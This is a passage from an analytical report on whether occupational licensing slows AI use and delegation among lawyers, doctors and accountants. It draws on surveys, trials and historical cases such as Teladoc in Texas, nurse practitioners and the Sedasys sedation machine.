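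AI has replaced doctors for a few narrow tasks, such as screening photographs of the eye for diabetic damage. Patients may more often be choosing on their own to use AI instead of a doctor. In the same survey, 30 percent of doctors thought most of their patients were probably using AI, but only 8 percent said most of their patients had told them so. These are doctors' guesses, and a survey of doctors can't count patients who asked a chatbot and never made an appointment.

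### Accountants

The data on accountants are the weakest. Thomson Reuters found that 34 percent of tax firms used generative AI and 14 percent used AI agents. Generative AI use was 8 percent in 2024 and 21 percent in 2025, according to Insightful Accountant's *79% of Tax and Accounting firms expect GenAI integration by 2027* (2025). Among tax and accounting professionals who used it, 69 percent did so for tax research, 53 percent for preparing tax returns and 53 percent for bookkeeping.

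Tax firms were 7 points behind law firms in using generative AI and about level in using agents. Most tax work isn't reserved for licensed professionals, so if licences were the main thing holding back everyday use, tax firms should be well ahead.

Accountants' attitudes fit the licensing explanation better. When Thomson Reuters asked professionals in 2024 what it would be ethical to let AI do, 65 percent of tax and accounting professionals were comfortable with AI recommending tax strategies, work that is mostly open to people without a license. Only 17 percent of legal professionals were comfortable with AI giving legal advice, which is reserved for lawyers. The answers may reflect the law or the risk of the work, but they don't show which.

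### Programmers, marketers and the wider economy

Programmers and marketers don't need a licence. In a 2025 survey of about 49,000 developers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84 percent used AI tools or planned to, but only about 31 percent used agents at work. In a 2024 survey of companies by the consultancy McKinsey, generative AI was most common in marketing and sales, where about two companies in five used it.

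| | Use AI at all | Delegate several steps | AI replaces the professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 62 percent in Texas, 83 percent in Bloomberg Law's survey | 16 percent of law firms | A few services in Utah |
| Doctors | 72 percent | No comparable figure | Eye screening, pilots in Utah |
| Accountants | 34 percent of tax firms | 14 percent of tax firms | Common for simple books and tax returns, absent from audits |
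| Programmers (2025) | 84 percent, including those planning to | About 31 percent of individuals | No law prevents it |

Some figures in the table count people and others count firms, so the comparison between programmers and lawyers is rough. A firm counts as using agents if one department has them, which makes the gap in the second column look smaller than it is. Even so, programmers were perhaps twice as likely as lawyers to delegate work to AI, but not much more likely to use AI at all.

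The Census Bureau surveys businesses rather than professionals, using a sample of about 1.2 million. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late April 2026, 19.8 percent of American businesses had used AI in some part of their work in the previous two weeks. A month earlier, the share was 35.3 percent among businesses with at least 250 employees and 45 percent in the information sector, which includes software companies. The overall share is far below those in surveys of professionals, partly because most businesses are tiny and a restaurant counts as much as a bank. The bureau's published sector figures don't show whether licensing affects AI use, because they group law and accounting firms with consultants, engineers and advertising agencies.

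Until October 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods and services, and 10 percent said yes. It then began asking about AI used in any business function, which accounts for some of the later rise.

Annual reports are another check, because American law forbids listed companies to mislead investors in them. Yu and colleagues had an AI model score the AI passages in the reports of S&P 500 companies. In 2025, 11 percent had built AI deeply into their business and another 10 percent used it in production. Among technology companies, 62 percent had done one or the other. Technology companies, which employ many programmers, therefore use AI much more deeply than other large companies, most of which are also outside the licensed professions.

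AI companies' usage records avoid errors from people misreporting what they do. In early 2025 Anthropic sorted about a million conversations with its Claude models by type of work. Computer and mathematical work made up 37 percent of the conversations, compared with 3.4 percent of American jobs. Legal work made up about 1 percent, roughly its share of jobs. Relative to their share of jobs, programmers therefore used Claude about ten times as much as lawyers. But Claude was especially popular with programmers, the legal figure included questions from non-lawyers, such as tenants asking about leases, and the data excluded lawyers' use of specialist products.

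*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller gap by matching users of OpenAI's consumer product to their occupations. Work accounted for 57 percent of messages from people in computer jobs and 44 percent of those from a group of other professionals that includes lawyers, doctors and teachers. The data excluded firms' own subscriptions, where a careful lawyer would put client work.

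### What AI can do in this work

Low use needs explaining because trials find large gains from AI. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues gave 127 law students six realistic tasks, such as drafting a memo, and randomly assigned which AI tool, if any, each student could use for each task. The tools were OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, and Vincent AI, a legal product that looks up sources before it answers. Both improved the quality of the work on four of the six tasks. Significant productivity gains ranged from 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview and from 38 to 115 percent with Vincent. Work done with o1-preview contained more invented sources than work done without AI, while work done with Vincent contained about as many.

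At those rates, a 10-hour job would take about 4 to 7.5 hours. The earlier example of a 10-hour matter cut to 3 hours assumes a larger gain than the trial's best result. That is reasonable for 2026, because o1-preview dates from 2024 and is several generations old. OpenAI's GDPval test gives an idea of how quickly models have improved since. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, accountants and nurse practitioners, without knowing which is which. The best model matched or beat the professional on 48 percent of tasks in September 2025, and a newer one did so on 71 percent by December. Those tasks come with clear instructions, though, while clients often don't know what they need to ask.

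*Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) combines a survey of 277 accountants with records from 79 small and mid-sized firms. Accountants who used generative AI served 55 percent more clients a week and spent 8.5 percent less of their time on data entry, and the firms finished their monthly accounts 7.5 days sooner. Accountants chose whether to use the software, so part of the difference may be that better organised accountants adopted it first. Nearly all of this work was bookkeeping, which needs no licence, so the study is evidence of what happens when accountants may rely on AI without a formal sign-off.

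The strongest medical result comes from a study in Science, summarised in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026). Microsoft's system and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests until they settled on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83 percent of the time, against 36 percent for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

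These cases were harder on the doctors than real practice is. A generalist would normally send the hardest ones to a specialist, and a simulated patient doesn't forget symptoms or leave them out from embarrassment. But the emergency cases are closer to ordinary work, and these differences don't easily explain the 33-point lead there. Given that lead, the share of doctors who use AI to help with diagnosis, 17 percent, seems very low.

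### Firm size, payment, data and liability

Firm size explains a lot of the difference in AI use within law, where everyone holds the same licence. *Full Generative AI Rollout More Than Doubles at US Law Firms* (Blake, 2026) reports that 28 percent of American firms with 20 or more lawyers had fully implemented generative AI across several practice areas in 2026, compared with 56 percent of those with 150 or more. Of these larger firms, 95 percent had clear policies on using AI for clients, compared with 26 percent of lawyers practising alone. The Census Bureau finds that larger firms also use AI more across the whole economy, so their size would hold small practices back with or without a licence.

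Many firms are also badly organised, a problem that could equally affect unregulated businesses such as marketing agencies. Legaltech Monitor's *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap* (2026) covers 1,816 professionals in 62 countries. Asked why their employer's AI plans had stalled, 47 percent said the tools weren't in place and 43 percent said nobody had trained staff to work in the new way.

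Comparing in-house lawyers with lawyers at firms helps to measure how payment affects AI use. Both hold the same licence, but in-house lawyers don't bill by the hour, and 56 percent of them used AI three or more times a week, compared with 47 percent at firms. Hourly billing may explain some of that gap. The rest could come from clients, since two-fifths of law firms had some clients who wanted them to use AI and others who forbade it.

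*When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) presents a more worrying theory about payment. In its model, AI first helps doctors with work they are paid for, and later replaces some of that work. The doctors' gain per case is s = B − θx, where B is what they save through AI's help, θ is their profit on each review they perform, and x is the number of paid reviews that AI replaces.

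Suppose AI saves a radiology practice $10 a scan and the practice earns $20 profit on each report. While AI only measures and sorts images, the practice gains $10 a scan and supports the technology. Once AI can report 30 percent of scans alone, the practice loses $6 of profit per scan, so its gain drops to $4. At 50 percent the gain is zero, and at 80 percent the practice is $6 a scan worse off, so it lobbies against the technology. Its loss grows as AI improves further. If the practice can influence which scans an insurer covers, patients miss out on more valuable uses of AI as it improves, and the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for widens.

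The insurer can regain doctors' support by requiring a paid human report that patients would not choose to pay for. More patients then get AI, along with a human review that is worth less than it costs. This is close to the present pattern in medicine, and it requires no licensing law because the requirement could be part of an insurer's payment rules.

Fooken and colleagues have not tested the model on data, and they say that their examples don't establish anyone's motives. In one example, American radiologists' associations supported AI assistance in 2020 but opposed letting AI interpret scans without a doctor's confirmation, citing unreliable performance. The model does offer a way to tell motives apart, since doctors on salaries should mind AI working alone much less than doctors paid per report. Denmark pays its hospital doctors by the hour, and in one suggestive case, researchers there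 have studied letting AI report normal chest X-rays on its own to cut radiologists' workload.

Confidentiality slows firms more than individuals. In a Thomson Reuters survey described by Legaltech Monitor, 34 percent of professionals used AI tools that their employer had not approved. More doctors worried about patients' privacy with tools from outside their institution (71 percent) than with its own tools (42 percent). A firm can mostly solve the confidentiality problem by paying for a secure system, which is easier for a large firm.

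Liability is harder to separate from licensing. When the American Medical Association asked doctors to rank seven regulatory changes that would make them trust and adopt AI, clear liability rules came first. But patients can sue over a careless diagnosis under negligence law, and they could still do so if licensing were abolished. Licensing adds the risk of losing the right to work. In Texas, 59 percent of lawyers who avoid AI cited ethical concerns, which probably include their professional duties, though some of them may simply dislike the technology.

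In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (2025), Yu, Talwalkar and their colleagues interviewed 16 Americans in medicine, law, journalism and public services. They grouped people's reasons into four types: their own background, their views of the AI, the consequences for themselves, and the effects on others. Journalists, who need no licence, also worried about invented facts. One legal researcher said it had become "a little shameful" to use ChatGPT for legal work. Some doctors disliked tools that give a single recommendation, because they are used to discussing hard cases with colleagues. Only two of the 16 worked in law, so the study is more useful for identifying reasons than for ranking them.

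Reliability looks like the most important of these reasons for now. Firm lawyers in Law360's survey were most concerned about wrong answers, ahead of malpractice claims. Among those who used AI three or more times a week, the share who felt positive about it fell from 73 to 51 percent in a year, even as use grew. An innovation officer at one firm thought lawyers trying harder tasks were running into limits they hadn't expected.

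### Why a sign-off rule gives high use and little delegation

A rule that licence-holders must review everything allows them to delegate work to AI but reduces the benefit of doing so. Suppose a job has six steps, and at each one a lawyer spends 2 minutes instructing the AI and 10 minutes checking its output, for a total of 72 minutes. An agent could run all six steps from a single instruction, but if the lawyer still had to check each output, the job would take 62 minutes, only 14 percent less. If the lawyer could check just the final result, it would take 12 minutes. Under a strict rule, lawyers would therefore use AI for drafting but have little reason to use agents. Better models wouldn't change that much, because the lawyer's own time would still limit output.

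Unreliable AI leads to the same behaviour even without a rule. If an agent gets each step right 95 percent of the time, it gets all six steps of a task right only about 74 percent of the time, so a sensible lawyer checks every step anyway. The programmers in the table are a useful comparison because no board required them to review an agent's code in 2025, and most of them still didn't use agents.

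Programmers have one advantage that may grow, because software can check software. In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) separates producing a first draft from judging whether it is right, and examines what happens when AI makes drafts easy to produce. If machines can check 20 percent of the work and people have time to check half of the rest, 60 percent gets checked. If the number of drafts then doubles but people's checking time does not, the checked share falls to 40 percent. If machines can check everything, the share stays at 100 percent. Tests can check a program, but no test shows that a legal argument will persuade a judge. Gan also assumes that people in every occupation, licensed or not, keep some of the judging however good AI becomes, because nobody can fully delegate certification and liability.

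The evidence so far suggests that licensing has little effect on how often professionals use AI, and its effect on how much they delegate is uncertain. It most clearly limits replacement, since software may prepare a tax return but not sign an audit opinion. If programmers stop reading every change as agents become more reliable, while lawyers still read every draft, licensing would become a much stronger explanation for differences in delegation, though programmers' better automatic tests would account for some of the gap.

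## Does loosening the rules speed up new technology?

To test whether licensing delays new technology, researchers can compare places with different rules or study what happened when rules changed. Surveys of who uses AI cannot show whether licensing causes delay, because every American state licenses its lawyers and doctors. Most of the available cases predate modern AI, and the results are mixed. Looser rules have often made a service cheaper or easier to get, but the technology spread widely only where customers or insurers were also willing to pay for it.

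### Digital skills in British and American job adverts

Most American states prohibit non-lawyers from owning law firms, while England and Wales allow it. If the ban holds back technology, British firms should be hiring more people who can build and run it. *Future of professional work* (Sako, Qian and Attolini, 2022) compared the two countries using online job adverts from 2014 to 2020, nearly 900,000 from the British legal sector and nearly 800,000 from the American one. An advert counted as digital if it mentioned any term on a long list, which included Python and machine learning but also "document review" and "workflow".

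They theorized that lawyers who guard their field closely, as American lawyers do, would do digital work themselves or give it to paralegals, while British firms would bring in data scientists and other non-lawyers. The table shows the percentage-point gap in the share of adverts asking for digital skills, adjusted for the year, the employer's number of adverts and its mix of staff.

| Adverts for | United States compared with Britain | British firms without outside-ownership licences compared with firms that have them |
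|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 1.2 higher | No clear difference |
| Paralegals and other legal staff | 1.5 higher | 1.4 higher |
| Non-legal staff | 4.0 higher | 3.4 higher |

Wherever the difference is clear, employers under the stricter rules asked for digital skills more often. That mostly fits the theory for lawyers and paralegals but contradicts it for non-legal staff, who under the theory should have had more digital work in Britain. It is also evidence against the idea that outside owners bring in technology.

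The American lead may have little to do with technology, though. In American lawsuits the two sides often exchange enormous numbers of documents, and firms hire temporary lawyers to read them. Adverts for this work would count as digital because "document review" is on the list. The gap between the countries was much larger for temporary lawyers (4.8 points) than for permanent ones (1.5). In the American legal sector, the median salary for lawyers was $66,560 in digital adverts and $90,224 in the rest, while British solicitors could expect £50,000 with digital skills and £45,000 without them. Sako and colleagues conclude that the American profession undervalues digital skills, but a large pool of poorly paid document reviewers would produce the same figures.

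The comparison within Britain has other problems. Firms licensed to have outside owners were 7 percent of regulated law firms but posted 25 percent of the adverts, more than four times as many per firm as other firms. They may have grown because of outside money, or firms that planned to grow may have applied for the licence. Job adverts also don't reveal when a firm buys software instead of hiring people to write it. The statistical models explain less than 2 percent of the variation between firms. The data stop in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, which a lawyer can use without any of the skills on the list.

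The European Commission's *Study on the impact of regulatory environment on digital automation* (2021) asked professionals about the rules directly. It surveyed 8,157 architects, engineers, lawyers and accountants in 12 countries in August and September 2020. Those who saw regulation as a bigger obstacle were less likely to have started automating. For lawyers, the rule that had a clear effect was the one that reserves tasks for them.

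Among professionals who had already started, however, those who complained more about regulation had automated more. The study suggests that heavy users notice the rules more because they run into more of them, which is plausible. But the first result is doubtful too, because the study measured opinions of the rules rather than the rules themselves, and a lawyer who has put off buying software may use the rules as an excuse.

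Respondents also rated regulation, in a category that included data protection, as less of an obstacle (3.30 out of 5) than cost (3.64) or a shortage of skills (3.51). Lawyers faced the tightest restrictions of the four professions, yet they scored 2.11 on the study's index of automation, about the same as engineers (2.10). Accountants scored highest, at 2.36. Software may suit accounting better than law or engineering, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of licensing either.

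### Teladoc in Texas

Telemedicine provides better evidence, because the technology already existed and a board tried to stop people using it. The Texas Medical Board's fight with Teladoc over prescribing without an in-person examination ran from 2010 until the legislature ended it in 2017. Courts blocked the board for most of that time, so the fight did not amount to a seven-year delay.

In June 2011 the Texas Medical Board told Teladoc that a 2003 rule already required a face-to-face examination. The rule said doctors should reach a diagnosis by acceptable practices "such as" a physical examination. A state court suspended the board's interpretation the next month, and an appeal court later held that the board had in effect replaced "such as" with "including". The board issued an emergency rule in January 2015, and a state court blocked it. The board adopted a permanent rule in April, but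 in *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board* (2015) the US District Court for the Western District of Texas blocked it five days before it was due to take effect.

Teladoc kept operating in Texas throughout the dispute. The state supplied about 23 percent of its revenue in 2014, according to Midpage's summary of the ruling, *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board* (2015). Texas has less than a tenth of the American population, so there is little sign that the dispute kept patients away, although Teladoc had a head start there because it began in Dallas.

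One of the board's rules did have an effect. From October 2010, Texas defined telemedicine as a consultation in which the doctor could see and hear the patient, and required a physical examination first. Teladoc responded by dropping video in Texas and keeping the phone, according to a later order by the US District Court for the Western District of Texas in *Teladoc, Inc. v. Texas Medical Board* (2015). The rule was meant to make doctors see their patients, but it left Texans with phone consultations, which give doctors less information than video.

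The evidence on price and safety favoured Teladoc. Its expert estimated that a call cost about $40, compared with $145 for an office visit and $1,957 for an emergency room visit. About half of Teladoc's patients had no regular doctor. The board's evidence of danger was mostly anecdotes, such as one about a patient who got ear drops for what turned out to be a sinus infection. The judge pointed out that Teladoc had anecdotes too, including one about a caller whose doctor recognised an early heart attack, and that doctors often prescribe antibiotics wrongly after seeing patients in person.

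The board lost because Teladoc could afford years of litigation, whereas a smaller company might have given up in 2011. The FTC and the Justice Department backed Teladoc in September 2016 (Hooper Lundy, 2017). The board dropped its appeal that October, the law firm King & Spalding reported, and the two sides paused the case to negotiate (Federation of State Boards of Physical Therapy, 2017).

### Telemedicine during and after the pandemic

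In March 2020 the federal government and the states relaxed two kinds of rules at almost the same time. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, began paying for video visits that patients made from home. It had previously paid for them mainly when a rural patient went to a clinic to make the call. Nearly every state also let doctors licensed elsewhere treat its residents.

The federal health department counted about 840,000 telehealth visits by Medicare patients in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020. Fear of infection caused much of this rise, so it overstates how much the old rules had limited use. Nearly half of Medicare patients had a telehealth visit in the spring of 2020, but only about one in eight did in a typical quarter of 2023. Medicare was still paying for calls from home, so most of the people who stopped using telemedicine did so by choice. Even so, use remained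 many times higher than in 2019, which suggests that the old payment rules had kept it well below what patients wanted. Some of the lasting increase probably came from patients and doctors learning to use the software during the emergency.

The licence waivers mattered less than the payment rules. Ateev Mehrotra and colleagues (2022), in *JAMA Health Forum*, found that 5 percent of Medicare patients who used telemedicine in the first half of 2021 had at least one visit with a doctor in another state. Most of those visits involved people who lived near a state border, and in most of them the patient had already seen the same doctor in person. Most states let the waivers lapse in 2021 and 2022. Given these figures, the lapse cannot have reduced total telemedicine use by much, though a patient with a rare disease could have lost their most important care if their specialist was in a distant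 state.

Permanent reform may have a larger effect than the licensing waivers did. The waivers were temporary, and few companies would build a national service if their permission to run it could end in a month. Doctors again need a licence in the patient's state, as Rebecca Allensworth told Marketplace, so those who want to work nationally have to get one from each state separately.

### Nurse practitioners

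Nurse practitioners are nurses with graduate training who can diagnose and prescribe. Many states have dropped the rule that a doctor must supervise them, so economists can compare the same work with and without the rule. The comparison is useful for AI because supervised nurse practitioners and supervised AI have a similar legal position.

Kleiner, Marier, Park and Wing (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, used insurance claims to compare the price of a check-up for a healthy child, a visit that varies little from place to place. The check-up cost 3 to 16 percent more in states with stricter rules. Nurse practitioners earned more where they had more independence and doctors earned less, as expected if they compete for the same patients. The economists found no effect on infant deaths or on the price of malpractice insurance, but both are crude measures of quality, since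 very few check-ups lead to a death or a lawsuit.

Other studies have found different results on quality, probably because they cover different work. In a randomised trial published by Mary Mundinger and colleagues in 2000, 1,316 patients received primary care from either nurse practitioners or doctors, and the two groups' health was about the same six months later. Traczynski and Udalova (2018) found that nurse practitioners' independence led to more routine check-ups and fewer emergency visits for conditions that good primary care can control.

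Chan and Chen (2022), in *The Productivity of Professions*, studied emergency departments run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had let nurse practitioners work without supervision. They compared patients who arrived when more or fewer nurse practitioners were on duty. Patients who saw a nurse practitioner rather than a doctor stayed 11 percent longer and were 20 percent more likely to have a preventable hospital admission within 30 days. But individual performance varied widely, and in 38 percent of random pairings the nurse practitioner did better than the doctor. Professional title was a poor guide to individual skill, and a licensing board might judge skill better by testing performance directly, as it could with software.

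Looser licensing affects prices less than the difference in pay would suggest. Nurse practitioners earn roughly half as much as doctors, but Medicare pays 85 percent of the doctor's rate for a nurse practitioner's visit, and looser licensing does not change that percentage. Medicare therefore saves 15 percent, and the clinic keeps whatever else it saves on wages.

The number of nurse practitioners grew even in regions where supervision by doctors was common. David Auerbach and colleagues (2020) estimated that it rose from about 91,000 in 2010 to 190,000 in 2017, with growth in every region of the country. Clinics hired nurse practitioners even when a doctor had to sign an agreement and sometimes charged for it. This supports the view that supervision rules affect prices and who gets the income more than they affect whether people use the service.

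### Sedasys

Sedasys, a machine made by Johnson & Johnson, gave patients the fast-acting sedative propofol during colonoscopies. It monitored breathing, oxygen and heart rate, prompted the patient through an earpiece to squeeze a handset, and reduced the dose if the responses slowed. Under propofol's American label, only people trained in general anaesthesia should give the drug, so clinics that used it usually needed an anaesthetist. The *Washington Post* reported in 2015 that the machine cost $150 to $200 a procedure, while an anaesthetist could cost $2,000.

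The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's automated sedation machine. Outside advisers to the FDA voted in its favour in 2009, but the agency rejected it in 2010. After an appeal, the FDA approved it in 2013, but only for healthy adults and where an anaesthesia professional was immediately available. Johnson & Johnson stopped selling it in March 2016 because few hospitals had bought it.

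The anaesthetists' opposition probably contributed to the delay and to the approval's condition that an anaesthetist be nearby, which reduced the savings. It explains the poor sales less well, because clinics had little reason to buy the machine. An anaesthetist normally bills the insurer separately, but the clinic had to pay for Sedasys. A clinic doing 5,000 colonoscopies a year would have spent at least $750,000 on it, and the insurers would have kept the savings. Some clinics also employed anaesthetists and earned money from their fees.

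Demand was also limited. Liu and colleagues (2012) found in *JAMA* that anaesthetists took part in about 30 percent of these procedures in 2009, up from about 14 percent in 2003. In most of the others, a nurse gave older and cheaper sedatives, so there was no anaesthetist for the machine to replace. Sedasys also produced lighter sedation than anaesthetists could, and many doctors and patients preferred deeper sedation. Goudra and Singh (2017), who are anaesthetists, blamed its failure on poor design.

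These causes are hard to separate fully. Without the FDA's condition, clinics with no anaesthetist on site could have bought the machine, and they stood to lose the least from using it. But if insurers had shared the savings with clinics, Sedasys might well have survived despite the condition.

### Spreadsheets and tax software

Accountants did not need permission to use VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program, when it went on sale in 1979. The OECD reports that the United States now has about 400,000 fewer bookkeepers and accounting clerks than in 1980, and over 600,000 more accountants. Cheaper calculation led clients to ask for more analysis. *An institutional taxonomy of adoption of innovation in the classic professions* (Cordasco, Gherhes and Brooks, 2021) argues that professionals welcome tools that speed up their existing work and resist those that take over expert tasks. The paper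 offers no data, but spreadsheets and Sedasys both fit the pattern. It also matters that the people who lost work to spreadsheets were mostly clerks, who had no licence to defend.

Tax software met hardly any legal resistance either, because people may prepare their own returns, but it still spread gradually. Electronic filing, a rough measure of software use, began as a small federal trial in 1986. It passed half of individual returns in 2005 and reached about nine in ten by the end of the 2010s, partly because a law required most paid preparers to file electronically. Even without a licensing barrier, this useful technology took about 30 years to become nearly universal, so a slow start in law or medicine is not necessarily due to licensing.

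The federal government tried to license people who prepare tax returns for others. In 2011 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) issued rules that would have made 600,000 to 700,000 unlicensed preparers pass an exam, pay annual fees and take 15 hours of courses a year. Three small preparers sued, and in *Loving v. IRS* (2014) a federal appeal court upheld a ruling against the agency. The IRS had relied on an 1884 law that let it regulate people who represent others before the Treasury, and the court held that filling in a return is not representing anyone. The ruling kept human preparers cheaper than they would have been, so it may even have slightly slowed the switch to software.

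The case for licensing preparers was good, however. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the odds of an accurate return were 72 percent higher with paid preparers in Oregon, which requires an exam, than in the rest of the country. Accuracy was below average in California, which requires courses but no exam. In a small undercover test in 2014, 17 of 19 preparers calculated the wrong refund. Arrow's worry that clients cannot judge the service seems right here, because a taxpayer whose refund is too large will usually be pleased with it.

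### How long the barriers lasted, and what AI changes

| Case | Main barrier | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teladoc in Texas | Examination in person before prescribing | About 7 years, mostly under court suspension | A lawsuit, then the legislature |
| Video visits for Medicare patients | Payment rules | About 20 years | The pandemic |
| Nurse practitioners | Supervision by a doctor | Since the 1960s; still in force in about half the states | State laws, one at a time |
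| Sedasys | FDA approval, then an anaesthetist on hand | 4 years from the advisers' vote to approval; the condition stayed | Nothing; the maker withdrew |
| Spreadsheets and tax software | Almost none | | |

Good evidence of safety did not end any of these barriers by itself. Mundinger's trial was published in 2000, but about half the states still require some form of supervision. The changes came when someone outside the profession, such as a company with money for lawyers or a government in an emergency, had a reason to act and the means to do so.

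Teladoc's history applies most directly to medical AI. A company that sells a cheap service can sue a medical board, as Teladoc did, or get the state to waive the rule first, as Doctronic did in Utah. These options are mostly unavailable in law, where the regulator is usually a state supreme court.

For AI that takes over part of a job, such as reading scans, Sedasys is the best comparison. Approval will not be enough for adoption if the clinic pays for the software while an insurer still pays the radiologist separately. Charging patients directly, as Doctronic does, probably would not work for expensive care.

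The nurse practitioners' slow progress is a worse guide to timing. They had to train for years and build up their numbers before they could lobby effectively, whereas one software company can serve a whole state at once and collect a safety record within months. AI companies also have far more money than nurses had. But legislators could see nurse practitioners as trusted local people, and an out-of-state company may get less sympathy after its first serious mistake.

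People who use a chatbot for their own legal or medical problems don't need a board's approval, so the right comparison is with spreadsheets and tax software. But tax software follows published rules and gives the same answer to the same inputs, while a chatbot can make mistakes its user has no way to notice.

These cases are of little help in one respect. A Teladoc call in 2017 was much the same service as in 2010, so each year of delay during the dispute did roughly the same harm. AI systems improve so quickly that a rule written for this year's model could still be in force several generations later, when it would be holding back a much better service than its drafters had in mind.

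## Who has gained from AI in these professions so far?

Owners of large law firms have had the clearest gains since lawyers took up AI, although AI probably explains only part of them. Their clients pay more per hour than before. Some people who go without a professional have also gained, because AI has made it easier to do their own legal work and look into their own symptoms, both of which the law allows. Some junior and support staff have lost out, as have courts and the people who must answer AI-written lawsuits.

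### Law firms' fees and profits

In the last quarter of 2025, American clients agreed to pay law firms hourly rates 7.1 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Thomson Reuters' *2025 Q4 Law Firm Financial Index* (2026). The rise was 7.0 percent in the next quarter, according to Thomson Reuters' *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026). Both increases were well above general inflation. Firms also sold 3.3 percent more work in the first of these quarters and 2.7 percent more in the second. Reuters' *U.S. law firm profits leapt in 2025, but ‘warning signs’ loom* reports that profits in the last quarter of 2025 were up 14.1 percent on the year, largely because of higher rates.

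Firms seem to be keeping the savings from AI, but these figures are not enough to confirm it. A client pays the hourly rate times the hours, so if rates rise 7 percent and AI cuts the hours on a matter by 10 percent, the client pays about 4 percent less. The indexes measure a firm's total workload, not the hours it spends on each matter, so they cannot show whether the same job has become cheaper.

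The boom also began too early for AI to be the main cause. Profits per lawyer at the 100 largest firms have risen nearly 54 percent since 2019, according to ABA Journal's *Law firms saw surge in demand and profits in 2025* (2026), while consumer prices have risen about a quarter. As late as 2024, fewer than a third of lawyers used AI.

AI can still add to profits without any change in fees. LawNext's *Legal tech spending surges 9.7% as firms race to integrate AI* (2026) reports that firms collect on average only 85.6 percent of the value of their junior lawyers' time, because they write off the rest. A junior who works 10 hours at $300 an hour therefore brings in about $2,570. If AI removes the 1.4 unpaid hours, the firm still collects about $2,570 and can sell the spare time to another client. The ban on billing for time saved by AI does not affect this gain.

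The Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Rates Report 2026* found that firms have also used their spending on AI to justify higher rates, and that clients are moving work to cheaper providers. Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* warned that many corporate legal chiefs planned to cut spending and that demand could shrink by the middle of the year. Demand was still growing in the first quarter, but firms' overheads had risen 8.3 percent, faster than their rates.

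Fixed fees would give clients a clearer price, and the move toward them started before AI. Clio, which sells software to small law firms, reported in 2024 that firms were charging flat fees on 34 percent more of their matters than in 2016. Clio's figure does not measure whether those fees have fallen since.

### Doctors' time and audit fees

Doctors have mostly gained a little time. Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two AI note-taking tools or to their usual methods. One tool cut the time spent on each note by 9.5 percent compared with usual methods, and the other made no clear difference. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day at 5 minutes each would save less than 10 minutes a day. Newer tools may save more time.

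Insurers may have to pay more when notes improve, because fuller notes can support higher bills. Riverside Health, a hospital group in Virginia, reported an 11 percent rise in the units of work that determine doctors' fees after it introduced AI note-taking. Some of the rise may come from care that doctors already gave but didn't record, or from extra patients seen in the time saved.

Medicare has tried to claim some of the savings. In January 2026 it cut the part of its fees that covers the doctor's own work by 2.5 percent for most services not priced by time, reasoning that doctors get faster with practice. It exempted ordinary office visits, where AI note-taking helps most. So whether patients and taxpayers gain depends heavily on how insurers set fees, and changing licensing law would not alter that by itself.

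Doctors' average pay rose 3.7 percent in 2024, according to Doximity, a professional network for doctors. Accountants' median pay rose 2.3 percent in the year to May 2024, slower than inflation, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Both figures are too old to show much about AI. The owners of accounting firms may have done better than their staff. Those owners now include private-equity investors, who have bought into the business side of the firms.

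KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, has won a lower fee from its own auditor, Grant Thornton UK. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that KPMG had told Grant Thornton to pass on savings from AI or risk losing the job. The fee fell 14 percent, from $416,000 to $357,000. KPMG knew what an audit costs to produce and could credibly threaten to switch auditors. A mid-sized manufacturer with one audit a year has less bargaining power, and one case does not show that audit fees are falling.

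### Juniors and support staff

Among American law graduates in the class of 2024, 93.4 percent had jobs about ten months after graduating, the highest rate the National Association for Law Placement had recorded. But large firms choose most of their recruits about two years ahead, so many of these jobs were offered in 2022 and 2023. LawNext reports that midsized firms and those ranked 101 to 200 by revenue have increased their headcount by more than 8 percent on average since January 2023.

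The outlook for entry-level staff looks worse in accounting. In August 2025 *Business Insider* reported an internal PwC plan to hire about a third fewer entry-level staff in the United States in 2028 than in 2025. The deepest cut, 39 percent, was in the division that does audits. PwC's reasons included AI, work moving abroad and fewer people leaving.

That doesn't fit well with the idea that a reserved task protects everyone who works on it. A new lawyer usually gets a licence within months of graduating. A new auditor typically works for a year or more without one, under a partner who signs the audit, and the law requires the partner's involvement but not the junior's. Medicine offers little evidence either way, since hospitals and federal funding limit the number of training posts, which reached a record of about 43,000 in the 2025 matching round.

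Support staff have no professional licence. Clifford Chance, a London law firm, cut about a tenth of its London support staff in late 2025, partly because of AI, and Baker McKenzie announced hundreds of such cuts worldwide in early 2026.

Young programmers have fared at least as badly as any of these groups. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records to show that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent between late 2022 and mid-2025. Law graduates did much better, which may be because licensing protects juniors. But a strong market for lawyers and earlier over-hiring in technology could also explain the difference, as could the sharp rise in interest rates in 2022, since technology firms depend more than law firms on cheap capital.

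### Self-service with a chatbot

The law allows people to do their own legal work, so someone can legally draft their own complaint with a chatbot instead of hiring a licensed lawyer. Whether the chatbot's maker is breaking the law is the unsettled question in Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI. The user also gives up the protections that come with hiring a licensed professional, including the option of suing that professional.

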